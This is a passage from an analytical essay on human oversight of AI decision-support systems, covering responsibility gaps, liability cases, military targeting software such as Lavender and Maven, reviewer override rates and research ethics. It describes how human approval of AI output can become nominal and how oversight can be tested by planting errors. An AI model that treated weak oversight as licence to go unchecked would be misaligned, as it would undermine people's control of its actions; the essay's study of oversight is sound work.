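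Models have also become much more accurate than those in most of these experiments. Skitka's students would have done better without their aid only if it had failed on about a fifth of events, and the best current models fail far less often on many factual questions. A verdict from such a model will often lead to faster decisions that are more accurate on average than those based on evidence alone. But in the military targeting task, the gap between the effects of wrong recommendations and wrong information was clearest when the aid was more reliable. Better models will make fewer mistakes, but people may catch a smaller share of them.

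## Who is responsible when the advice was wrong

Suppose the ward software diagnoses sepsis, the doctor orders the usual drug, and the patient dies because the real problem was internal bleeding. "Who was responsible?" could mean whose actions brought about the death (causal responsibility), who deserves blame for it (moral responsibility), or who must pay compensation or face punishment (legal responsibility). The answers can differ. The nurse who gave the drug helped cause the death, but few people would blame her for following a proper order. Even a careful manufacturer may have to pay for harm from a defective product.

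The usual view of informing and deciding systems rests on the rule that whoever makes a choice is responsible for it. Here the doctor chose the drug, so the doctor is responsible. Under this rule, everyone knows who is responsible before anything goes wrong, and the doctor has a good reason to check the diagnosis.

The rule relies on the idea that responsibility requires control. According to Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), people are responsible for an action only if they know the relevant facts and can choose freely among suitable alternatives. A manufacturer passes control of a machine to the user by explaining in the operating manual what the machine will do. Someone who burns down their house through normal use of a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. On this account, the doctor who makes the final choice is responsible only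 if they also have some way of telling when the diagnosis might be wrong.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias argued that when machines learn, nobody may have enough control over what they do to deserve the blame for it. He called this the responsibility gap. In one of his examples, an office lift that adapts to the building's traffic leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The lift has changed its own settings since it left the factory, so the manufacturer couldn't have predicted the delay.

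Another of his examples is a program that only provides information. It looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images, in places with no experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but took much less care to avoid telling healthy people they have one. An expert could check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but Matthias points out that nobody would need the program if an expert were available. The simple rule would therefore make a rural health worker answer for a diagnosis they can't judge.

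The gap seems narrower than Matthias suggests. Suppose tests show that the program wrongly finds cancer in 80 of every 1,000 healthy people. Nobody can predict which 80, but the designers and any clinic that reads the test results know roughly how many to expect. A clinic that starts treatment without arranging a second test is responsible for that choice. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a machine without proper warnings. He also says society sometimes adopts a risky technology because its benefits outweigh its risks. A patient harmed by such a technology may have nobody to blame, but insurance or taxes can still pay for the harm.

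His argument works better for machines that keep learning after delivery, like the lift, because they change after the manufacturer has tested them.

### Moral crumple zones

People often find someone to blame, but it may be the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame for a system they barely control, which protects the system's reputation.

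Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level in the reactor core, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission found problems throughout the plant's organisation, but said the accident would have been minor without the human failures.

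Under the simple rule, the operators were responsible, because the instruments provided information and the operators chose what to do. Elish agrees that they made the accident worse. But they made a bad choice largely because their information was poor. The designers had decided what the control room would display, and the managers had kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

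Elish also discusses the Uber crash in Tempe, where the operator fits the description less well because she was streaming a television show instead of watching the road. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and in 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of probation. She was at fault, but holding her fully responsible doesn't reduce the blame that others deserve for choosing the braking delay and for Uber's poor supervision.

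### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to define the control that people need over a system to be responsible for what it does. The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, but they meant their account to apply more widely. They argue that a person's presence isn't enough, since their job might only be to push a button when a light comes on. Being able to change the result isn't enough either, if the person can't respond properly in the circumstances or doesn't understand what the system can do.

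They set two necessary conditions, which they call tracking and tracing. Tracking means that the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. One image classifier labelled animals as wolves or huskies based on whether there was snow in the background. It failed this condition despite its good results, because it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Sepsis software could also fail if it relied mainly on whether a doctor had already ordered tests for sepsis. It would look accurate but miss patients whom nobody suspected of having sepsis.

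Tracing means that at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand what it does and that others may justly blame them for its effects. That person may be someone other than the system's operator. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but is responsible for choosing to drink before driving. Similarly, a hospital director who installs sepsis software without asking how well it works on the hospital's own patients could be responsible for a death months later.

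Users also have a duty to check whether a system will let them do their job properly, and designers have a duty to make that check possible. These duties are more useful than the simple rule for the ward because they identify what to fix before anyone is harmed. If the doctor can't find out how often the software is wrong, the designers have already failed.

The conditions don't specify whose reasons the system should track, and a hospital that wants fewer false alarms may disagree with a patient who is more afraid of a missed diagnosis. The tracing condition may also be too easy to satisfy, because one engineer who understands the software could be enough, even if that engineer has no say in how the ward uses it. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) notes that meaningful human control is still vague and contested in law.

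### Measuring a person's share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a way to measure how much a person contributes to what a system does. If an observer who knows the machine's output can always predict the final action, the person's measured share is zero. If the output doesn't help to predict the action at all, the share is one. In symbols, where Y is the machine's output and Z is the final action:

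share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and an event that is certain to happen has none. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the action before anyone sees the machine's output, and H(Z | Y) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards.

Suppose an alarm is on half the time. The operator acts on 95% of the alarms and holds back on 95% of the occasions when the alarm is silent. Overall the operator acts half the time, so H(Z) is one bit. Once the observer knows whether the alarm was on, the remaining uncertainty is

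−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits

The operator's share is therefore about 0.29. It is much larger than 5% because even a few departures make the action noticeably harder to predict. If the operator followed the machine 99% of the time, the share would be about 0.08. The share also depends on what the operator does when the alarm is silent. An operator who acts on 95% of alarms and never acts without one has a share of only about 0.14.

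A share of 0.29 means that the operator's action varies independently of the machine to that degree over many cases, not that the operator caused 29% of the accidents. Good and bad departures from the machine's output count equally, so an operator who ignored one alarm in 20 at random could have the same share as one who ignored only the false ones. An operator who always did the opposite of what the machine indicated would have a share of zero, because the output would predict the action perfectly. The share is also an average, so it is of little use in judging a single case. If the operator ignores a true alarm and someone is hurt, the operator made the difference on that occasion.

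Using a weapon system as their example, Douer and Meyer calculated the share of responsibility an ideally rational operator would have if they also had some independent information. The operator's share fell below 20% when the machine was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, and was close to zero when the machine was more than three times as good. These figures were the same whether the operator had to approve each action or could only stop it. Douer and Meyer warn that keeping a person in the loop may then expose that person to unfair liability without giving them much influence.

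The share was higher when the operator and the designers disagreed about how bad each kind of mistake was. When the machine was three times as good as the operator, the share rose from under 10% to between 40% and 50% if the operator's and designers' thresholds for acting differed more than tenfold. So a doctor who is worse than the software at diagnosis could still have a large effect on treatment by weighing the side effects differently.

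A low causal share doesn't necessarily mean that a person deserves little blame. A doctor who stops examining patients and accepts all of the AI's diagnoses has a share of zero, but is more to blame for a mistake than one who examines every patient and sometimes disagrees. The first doctor's share is zero because of this neglect. If blame were proportional to causal share, people could avoid blame by checking less.

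Another doctor might accept every diagnosis because the hospital allows ten seconds per patient and hides the chart. That doctor's share is also zero, but the blame belongs mostly to whoever designed the job. Because the measure is the same for both doctors, an investigator has to find out what each could have done and what their duties were.

### Whom people blame

Experiments show how people assign blame, which may differ from how they should. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two surveys about bail that used real defendants' records from Florida. In one, 200 people read about judges who followed advice from either an AI program or another judge. In the other, 194 read about cases that either an AI program or a judge decided alone. Participants used a seven-point scale to rate how much they agreed with statements about the adviser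 or decision-maker.

In both surveys, people gave AI programs and humans similar amounts of blame, causal responsibility and liability, even though they rated humans higher on having the authority, skill and duty to do the job, by at least 0.2 points on the scale. They also wanted AI programs to justify their decisions as much as judges do. The survey about advice had no questions about the judge who followed it, so it can't show whether the advice reduced the judge's blame.

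Longin, Bahrami and Deroy measured both in *Intelligence brings responsibility* (2023). In their main study, 746 people read about a driver who either crashed or avoided a crash, with an AI assistant either on or off. A follow-up with 194 people replaced the AI with an ordinary warning device and covered only crashes. The table shows how responsibility ratings changed, on a 200-point scale, when the assistant or device was on.

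| Situation | Driver | Assistant or device |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistant, crash | −28 | +47 |
| AI assistant, crash avoided | −43 | +137 |
| Ordinary device, crash | −17 | −14 |

After a crash, people still held the driver much more responsible than the AI, by 68 points. When the driver avoided the crash, people gave the AI about as much credit as the driver. The changes with the ordinary device were not statistically significant in the main analysis, though the driver's rating fell somewhat. The clearer difference is that people assigned some of the responsibility to the AI but not to the ordinary device, even though they described both as tools.

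Participants held the AI partly responsible, and to the same degree, whether it spoke instructions or only drew the driver's attention by making the steering wheel vibrate. They therefore don't seem to have followed the simple rule. But the study didn't vary whether the advice was right, so it doesn't show how people divide the blame for bad advice.

Blaming the AI has a practical drawback because a program can't compensate anyone. If people blame the driver less and the program more, it matters a great deal whether they would also expect the company that made the program to pay. Neither experiment included questions about the company.

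It is harder to work out which person or program to blame when there are several advisers. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), 26 people each played six rounds of a naval battle game with two AI advisers. One recommended how many aircraft to use for defence and the other how many for attack. Players made decisions every minute but saw their final score only at the end, after up to seven minutes.

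The timing of the defence mattered most. Players did better when they sent defending aircraft late and gradually, but the defence adviser tended to recommend sending several at once as soon as the enemy arrived. After a bad round, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late, even when they kept the same overall defence and so left the more serious mistake uncorrected.

Parakh and Feigh interpret this as players blaming the wrong adviser. That is plausible, but they inferred it from what players did, not from asking them whom they blamed. Holding back the attack keeps aircraft in reserve for defence, so it may have been a sensible response to losing. Players who had defended as the defence adviser recommended also often changed their strategy after losses. The same problem could arise in a hospital that uses one program for diagnosis and another for dosing. If a patient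 gets worse three days after a wrong diagnosis, staff may stop trusting the dosing program instead of the diagnostic one.

### Liability for following or rejecting advice

Some makers of autonomous diagnostic software accept liability for its mistakes, but when software advises a professional, legal responsibility still mostly starts with the professional. Roughly speaking, a doctor is negligent under American and British law if a competent doctor would not have acted the same way. Following the software's advice is not a complete defence, but a doctor who rejects it is not automatically at fault. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2020) observed that courts had so far seemed reluctant to hold developers of healthcare AI liable.

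Courts have been stricter with lawyers who don't check what AI tells them. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, and stood by those cases when the court questioned them. The judge saw nothing inherently wrong with using a reliable AI tool, but said lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. The two lawyers could have discovered the mistake by looking up the cases.

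An ordinary customer may not have to check the advice. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The correct policy was elsewhere on the airline's website, but the tribunal saw no reason for him to doubt one part of the site more than another. The chatbot only gave information and the passenger chose to buy the ticket, so this ruling doesn't fit the simple rule. Both cases make more sense if responsibility depends on who could reasonably be expected to catch the mistake.

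Medical cases are harder to learn from, because most settle out of court or take years. So researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors in invented cases. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment where more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. People were more likely to hold the radiologist liable if the AI had found the problem than if the AI had missed it too. They were more lenient if they were told how often the AI was wrong.

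The software's false alarm rate should matter to a jury. Suppose the software flags 60 of every 1,000 scans, and only ten of those 60 show a real bleed. A radiologist who rejects a flag after a careful look will usually be right, but the jury sees only the case that went wrong.

The same research group tested whether the order of work matters. In a 2026 experiment described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. When the radiologist looked at the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, nearly 75% said the radiologist had failed in the duty of care. When the radiologist looked both before and after seeing the AI's result, 53% said so. The mistake and the harm were the same in both cases, so people seem to have given the radiologist credit for an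 independent judgment.

These participants read a short description and answered alone, while real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with each other. The results are still a useful warning about incentives. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, said that radiologists face pressure not to disagree with AI, because disagreeing will count against them if they are wrong. Patients may then have unnecessary scans and tests. A second look also takes time, which reduces the saving that led the hospital to buy the software.

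Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* reports an experiment in which 2,000 American adults judged a doctor who had accepted or rejected AI advice to give either standard or unusual treatment. The researchers concluded that even doctors who accept advice to give unusual treatment are probably safer from lawsuits than many people think. This lower legal risk could help patients when the unusual treatment is right for them, but it also makes it easier for doctors to accept bad advice.

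Radiologists disagree about who should be responsible for AI. In a European survey cited by *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to be legally responsible for a bad outcome, and another 41% favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer.

European law is moving towards the second group's view. A new EU directive on product liability, which covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026, counts software as a product. An injured patient has to show that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A doctor's carelessness doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient. A manufacturer therefore can't escape liability for defective diagnostic software just because a doctor made the final choice.

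However, the directive doesn't count information itself as a product. An Austrian newspaper column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was injured. In 2021, under the previous rules, the EU's Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product. Software that misreads a scan probably would be. It is less clear how a court would treat a chatbot that accurately repeats bad advice from a website. The court could find the software defective for presenting the advice, or treat the advice as information that the directive doesn't cover.

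## Whether human approval is still a decision in working systems

Military officers who approve targets proposed by software can be in the same position as the doctor with ten seconds per patient and no chart. A mistake may kill dozens of people, and the records of how the officer decided are usually secret.

### Autonomous weapons and targeting software

Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it can select and attack targets without further human input. One example is a ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles. A decision-support system for targeting combines satellite images, intercepted messages and other intelligence, then finds, ranks or proposes targets for a person to approve. It has no weapon attached. The hospital equivalent is software that diagnoses a patient and recommends a drug but doesn't control the pump that delivers it.

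The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) sets American policy on autonomous weapons. It requires weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Apart from some defensive and non-lethal systems, autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected, don't need this extra approval.

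The directive applies only to weapons, so it mostly excludes software that proposes targets for missiles on a distant ship, even if the proposal largely determines what the missiles hit. Debates about autonomous weapons also tend to leave such software out, because a person still approves each attack. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the chain of software leading to a strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. The review would then cover the stage where much of the choosing now happens. But it is hard to decide which software to include, since a map or a spreadsheet of coordinates also helps people choose targets.

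On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the defence secretary that a rapid rewrite could shorten testing or limit operators' ability to exercise judgment. Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) reports that a Senate committee voted to put the existing directive into law. But the bill doesn't explain what human judgment would look like, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. If the bill also keeps the directive's scope, it won't cover most targeting software.

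### Lavender in Gaza

The best-known allegations about such software concern Lavender, an Israeli system. In April 2024 the magazine *+972* and the Hebrew news site Local Call published interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to an armed group, and that early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man. The officers also said the army knew from a sample that about 10% of Lavender's identifications were wrong.

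The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources and said analysts must examine each target independently. Human Rights Watch (2026) says it has documented Israel's use of automated digital tools in Gaza, some of which use AI. The military and the officers agree that the software exists and that people approve the strikes, but they disagree about whether the software identifies militants and how much work the approval involves.

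If the officers' figures are right, one person spending about 20 seconds on each name could have reviewed all 37,000 in about 206 hours. Spending ten minutes on each would have taken more than 6,000 hours. An error rate of 10% would mean about 3,700 people were wrongly marked, though the figures don't show how many of them the army attacked.

What the officer checked matters as much as how long the check took. Checking that the target is a man catches cases where the software has marked a woman. It doesn't catch a man who shares a militant's name or has bought a militant's old phone, the kind of error the officers described. The Lemkin Institute, which campaigns against genocide, argues that a 20-second assessment can't amount to meaningful control over targeting. That seems right if the 20 seconds were the only human check. If analysts had already spent hours on each name, as the military's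 account suggests, a short final approval would be much less alarming.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a missile strike hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put the toll at at least 175, including scores of young children.

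In March, Michigan Public (2026), citing an official who was not authorised to speak publicly, reported that a preliminary American assessment had found the United States at fault. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said that the military was still investigating and never targets civilians, which does not rule out a mistake about what the building was. Trump said in June that he had seen nothing to make him believe the missile was American. Associated Press (2026) reported that by July the administration still hadn't directly accepted blame. Lawmakers say that the investigator submitted a first version of the report in April, according to Egypt Independent. The Pentagon had not published it by late October.

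Most public information about the cause therefore comes from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg. *Probe Reveals Reason for US Bombing of Iranian Girls School* (2026), a summary of Bloomberg's June story by the Russian state outlet RT, says that an American analyst noticed in 2019 that a supposed naval facility in Minab was a school. The analyst recorded this in a tool that was not connected to the official database the Pentagon uses to prepare strikes, so the correction never reached commanders.

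In September, Bloomberg reported that investigators had also found old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) repeats these findings, but its headline mentions only AI and goes well beyond Bloomberg's account.

The AI system in question is Palantir's Maven Smart System. Senior American officials said that the Pentagon relied on it in Iran to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Maven also uses Anthropic's language model Claude. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude doesn't directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final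 decision, but the military has not publicly said who that was or what they saw.

The workload was heavy. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, citing the Washington Post, says that the military added hundreds of locations to its lists of potential targets in the weeks before the attack. Each location came with a lot of intelligence, some of it several years old. The New Yorker reported that a person needed four clicks to go from identifying a target to destroying it. The number of clicks shows how little effort the software requires, but not how long anyone spent on Minab.

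It is also unclear whether the strike would have happened without Maven. The site was already in the official database as a military facility, so a planner working by hand could have chosen it too. Kevin Baker, a technology scholar quoted by Small Wars Journal, blames the people who failed to update the database and those who "built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal." Maven's speed may well have left less time for someone to notice the error. But if Bloomberg's sources are right, the error had already gone uncorrected through more than six years of slower work.

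The database also limited how many errors human approval could have caught. Suppose software proposes 1,000 sites, and 20 of them are civilian buildings that the database still lists as military. An officer who checks every proposal against the same database will approve all 20, whether each check takes ten seconds or ten minutes. An officer who has recent images and recognises 70% of the civilian buildings will approve six of the 20.

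### The case for targeting software

Officials who defend Maven say that targeting in the Iran campaign was better overall than it could have been without the system, even counting Minab, according to Developments Today's *A Strike That Changed the Debate*. This may be true, since one terrible mistake is weak evidence about the average strike. Testing it would require comparing the rates of mistaken strikes with and without Maven on similar targets.

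The available accuracy figures are less favourable. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data in which human analysts correctly identified 84% of objects and Maven about 60%, with Maven falling below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. Bloomberg published those data in 2024, and newer versions of Maven may be much better. The figures also measure how well Maven recognises objects such as trucks in images, which is a different task from knowing that a naval building has become a school.

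A more persuasive argument is that people make terrible mistakes without AI. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading an American platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all seemed to confirm that the enemy was close, so he authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two American soldiers were wounded. Ramos thinks that AI that flagged contradictions might have helped, but he still wants people to make the lethal decision in close combat.

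Software could have helped in the same way at Minab. A program that compared the Pentagon's databases might have found the analyst's 2019 note. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, has since expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. This is a good use of AI that only informs, as long as the checking program has sources that the targeting program lacks.

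Supporters also say that commanders keep the decision. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) explains that in British doctrine this decision involves a legal adviser, who considers whether forces could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser, who considers whether they should. A lawful strike might still divide an alliance or turn a community against the troops who depend on it for information. No fixed rule settles the policy question, so it is easy to skip when targets arrive quickly. Summers wants governments to agree now on which judgments people must keep, and to use AI to improve oversight as well as to speed up strikes.

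At a hearing on AI and human rights in Washington on September 16, 2026, witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), named both decision-support systems and autonomous targeting tools. The five listed witnesses came from human rights groups, research institutes and a university. None represented the Pentagon, so the hearing was a better guide to critics' concerns than to how officers approve targets.

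### What the United States and China said

Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) In its account, China said more generally that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*.

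Xi and President Biden had reached a narrower but clearer agreement earlier, in November 2024, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published statements affirming this.

Bessent's wording would rule out an autonomous weapon that chose whom to attack with nobody involved, at least if choosing a target counts as a military decision. It leaves open almost every question about software that only informs. A person who spends 20 seconds on a name counts as involved, and so does one who clicks four times. If Petraeus is right about Minab, that strike would have complied too. It's also unclear from the wording whether ranking 1,000 sites is itself a military decision or only preparation for one.

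The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation called for more in a letter published in June. Its proposal would cover any AI-enabled system involved in lethal force and require a person to approve each target with "enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment." This is much closer to a standard an inspector could apply, although someone would still have to define "enough".

### How often officials overrule a score

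Civilian agencies have better data on whether people depart from software's recommendations. In 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began using a program to help staff decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. The program uses government records to score each report from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities will later remove the child from home. Staff investigate the highest-scoring reports by default, and a worker who wants to close the case instead needs a supervisor's approval.

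Workers disagreed with the program about a third of the time, according to researchers whose work the Associated Press described in 2022, which suggests that people don't always rubber-stamp a score. Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, found that following the program alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which the county investigated reports about Black and white children. Workers reduced the gap to 9%. This shows that the workers had a real effect, though it doesn't prove that each decision was better.

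A more direct test came when a technical fault made the program miscalculate some of its inputs for a time, so workers saw wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) calculated what the scores should have been and found that workers were less likely to follow the program when the displayed score was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval. Workers also knew what the caller had reported, which the score left out, and this probably helped them notice that something was wrong.

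Polish job centres had a very different result. From 2014 a program sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Staff could change the group, but early official figures showed that they did so in only 0.58% of cases. Their reasons for not changing it included lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective. Both systems had a human in the loop who was allowed to disagree.

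### Green's case against oversight rules

Green (2022) examined 41 policies that call for people to supervise the algorithms governments use in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require officials to keep discretion, and others call for oversight to be "meaningful". He argued that people mostly can't do what these policies require of them, based on evidence that includes laboratory findings on overreliance like those described earlier.

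Green thinks that such rules can therefore do harm. A legislature worried that a benefits program makes unfair mistakes may accept the program if it is promised that officials will review every result. The mistakes continue because the officials can't spot them. When one is discovered, the agency can blame the official who approved it, which puts that person in a moral crumple zone.

He wants an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight. The public or its representatives should then be able to review and reject the plan. This moves the burden of proof from the official who uses the software to the institution that bought it. He doesn't conclude that agencies should remove the human overseers.

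Workers in Allegheny did catch some mistakes, which is evidence against the claim that oversight can't work. But they had information of their own, and researchers measured what they did, so the case fits quite well with Green's proposal that agencies test oversight first.

A defender of oversight rules could also say that a weak check is better than none. That is true if an agency would use the software anyway, since even an official who catches one mistake in ten does some good. But if the agency could adopt the software only because review was promised, the fair comparison is with not using the software at all. Armed forces would add that without Maven they would still select targets from the same faulty database, only more slowly.

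Public review is harder in war because publishing how a targeting system works could help the enemy, but legislators can still review secret evidence in private. The Senate bill would require the Pentagon to give Congress reports of incidents involving autonomous weapons and details of its safety tests. Extending those requirements to targeting software would apply much of Green's proposal without making the software public.

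### Measuring whether approval is real

An organisation can measure whether its reviewers have enough time. If software proposes 100 targets an hour and a proper check takes ten minutes, the organisation needs at least 17 reviewers. With five, each target gets at most three minutes. The organisation should find out how long a proper check takes by watching experienced people work without a queue, because an average from a busy day only shows how long reviewers had.

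Reviewers also need evidence that didn't come through the software. An agency can record how often reviewers open a source the software didn't use, and how old that source is. At Minab, a recent photograph would probably have helped more than another hour with the official database.

Authority to refuse depends partly on the rules and partly on what happens after a refusal. The Polish staff formally had this authority but were afraid to use it. People will also refuse less often if approving takes one click while refusing takes a form and a call to a superior. An agency can count these extra steps and check how often superiors reverse a refusal or reprimand the person who made it.

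The rate of refusal is informative only alongside the software's error rate. Suppose the software is wrong in a share e of cases, and people refuse a share r of its proposals. Even if every refusal is correct, the share of errors that get through is at least

(e − r) / e

If 10% of proposals are wrong and reviewers refuse 1% of all proposals, at least 90% of the errors get through. The same refusal rate would be fine if the software were wrong only once in 1,000 cases.

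A high override rate doesn't prove that people are thinking about each recommendation. A 2006 review of drug safety alerts found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of them, often because so many were irrelevant. Doctors who are used to dismissing alerts may also dismiss an important one.

The most direct test is to plant mistakes and see whether reviewers catch them. Airport security does this by inserting images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags and recording whether the screener notices. An armed force could do the same in exercises by adding schools and hospitals to target lists under outdated military labels and counting how many its officers approve. If they approved most of them, the force would know before a war that its officers miss most mistakes of this kind.

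## How the distinction bears on people in experiments

Researchers who test AI with people often mislead them to find out how they behave, much as an armed force would mislead its own officers by planting schools in a practice target list. Unlike a commander, researchers usually need the participants' consent and the approval of an ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the United States.

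### Three duties to participants

American committees work from the Belmont Report, which a national commission issued in 1979 and which sets out three principles (HHS, *Read the Belmont Report*). Respect for persons means letting people choose what happens to them, and protecting those who can't choose for themselves. Beneficence means avoiding harm, maximizing likely benefits and minimizing likely harms. Justice means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly. One of the commission's examples of injustice was the Tuskegee study, in which researchers withheld effective treatment from poor, rural black men to follow the course of untreated syphilis, a disease that affects people of every background.

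When a hospital wants to test its sepsis software, a committee applies these principles by asking whether patients will get enough information, understand it and agree freely. The Belmont commission thought volunteers might want to know more than ordinary patients, because they take on risks that their own care doesn't require. The committee also asks whether the study needs people at all, and estimates separately how likely each harm is and how bad it would be. A missed infection, for example, may be rare but deadly. Finally, the committee asks why the hospital chose this ward. If the only reason is that its patients are poor and seldom complain, the hospital should run the study elsewhere.

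These duties apply to research, which the commission defined as work designed to test a hypothesis and add to general knowledge, but not to ordinary care. A hospital that buys the sepsis software and switches it on may therefore not need a committee's review, while one that switches it on for half its patients and publishes the comparison will. This is odd, since the first hospital's patients run the same risk and nobody learns from it. The commission saw the problem and urged early formal research on radically new procedures.

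### What changes when the software decides

When software only informs a doctor, the doctor may catch its mistakes before they affect a patient. The patients bear the physical risk, but the doctors are often participants too, because researchers record how they respond to the software. The risks to doctors are easy to overlook. A record that a doctor accepted nine of the software's ten wrong diagnoses could damage that doctor's career or be used in a lawsuit. Doctors may also find it hard to refuse to take part if their head of department runs the study. Researchers can reduce both problems by removing names from the records and having someone outside the department recruit participants.

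When software acts on its own decisions, no doctor checks them first, so researchers need another way to stop it. They could give a nurse an off switch, build a dose limit into a drug pump, or have someone review the results every day. These safeguards work at different speeds, and a daily review can't stop an overdose that kills within hours.

Patients need to know different things depending on whether the software gives advice or acts. If it gives advice, the consent form should explain that the doctor will see its output and can ignore it, and should state how often it has been wrong. If it acts, patients also need to know whether anyone checks each action first, how fast someone could intervene, and how to leave the study. A statement such as "AI will support your care" is too vague for either study because it would fit both. When a protocol ties the treatment to the software's diagnosis,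 patients should get the fuller explanation, even though the software only describes their condition.

Neither form protects people outside the study. The woman whom Uber's test car killed in Tempe was a bystander who had never agreed to take part in the experiment. American research rules protect "human subjects", who are roughly the people researchers interact with or collect private information about. She probably wouldn't have counted as one, and a company's road test generally falls outside those rules anyway. The Belmont commission wanted reviewers to consider risks to families and to society at large. Bystanders depend almost entirely on that part of the review, because nobody can ask for their consent in advance.

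### From silent trial to advice to action

Medical researchers can limit these risks by giving software influence in stages. In a silent trial, the software runs on live cases but staff can't see its output. This tests whether it works as well on the hospital's current patients as it did on old records. A wrong output can't change anyone's treatment, so ethics committees can often waive individual consent, although patients' privacy is still at risk.

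At this stage, a team at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children tested software that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have a blockage (Kwong and colleagues, 2022, *The silent trial*). They measured how well it ranked infants with a blockage above those without one, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The software had scored 0.90 during development but only 0.50 on new patients. The infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the format of the images had all shifted. After the team dealt with these changes, the software scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of patients.

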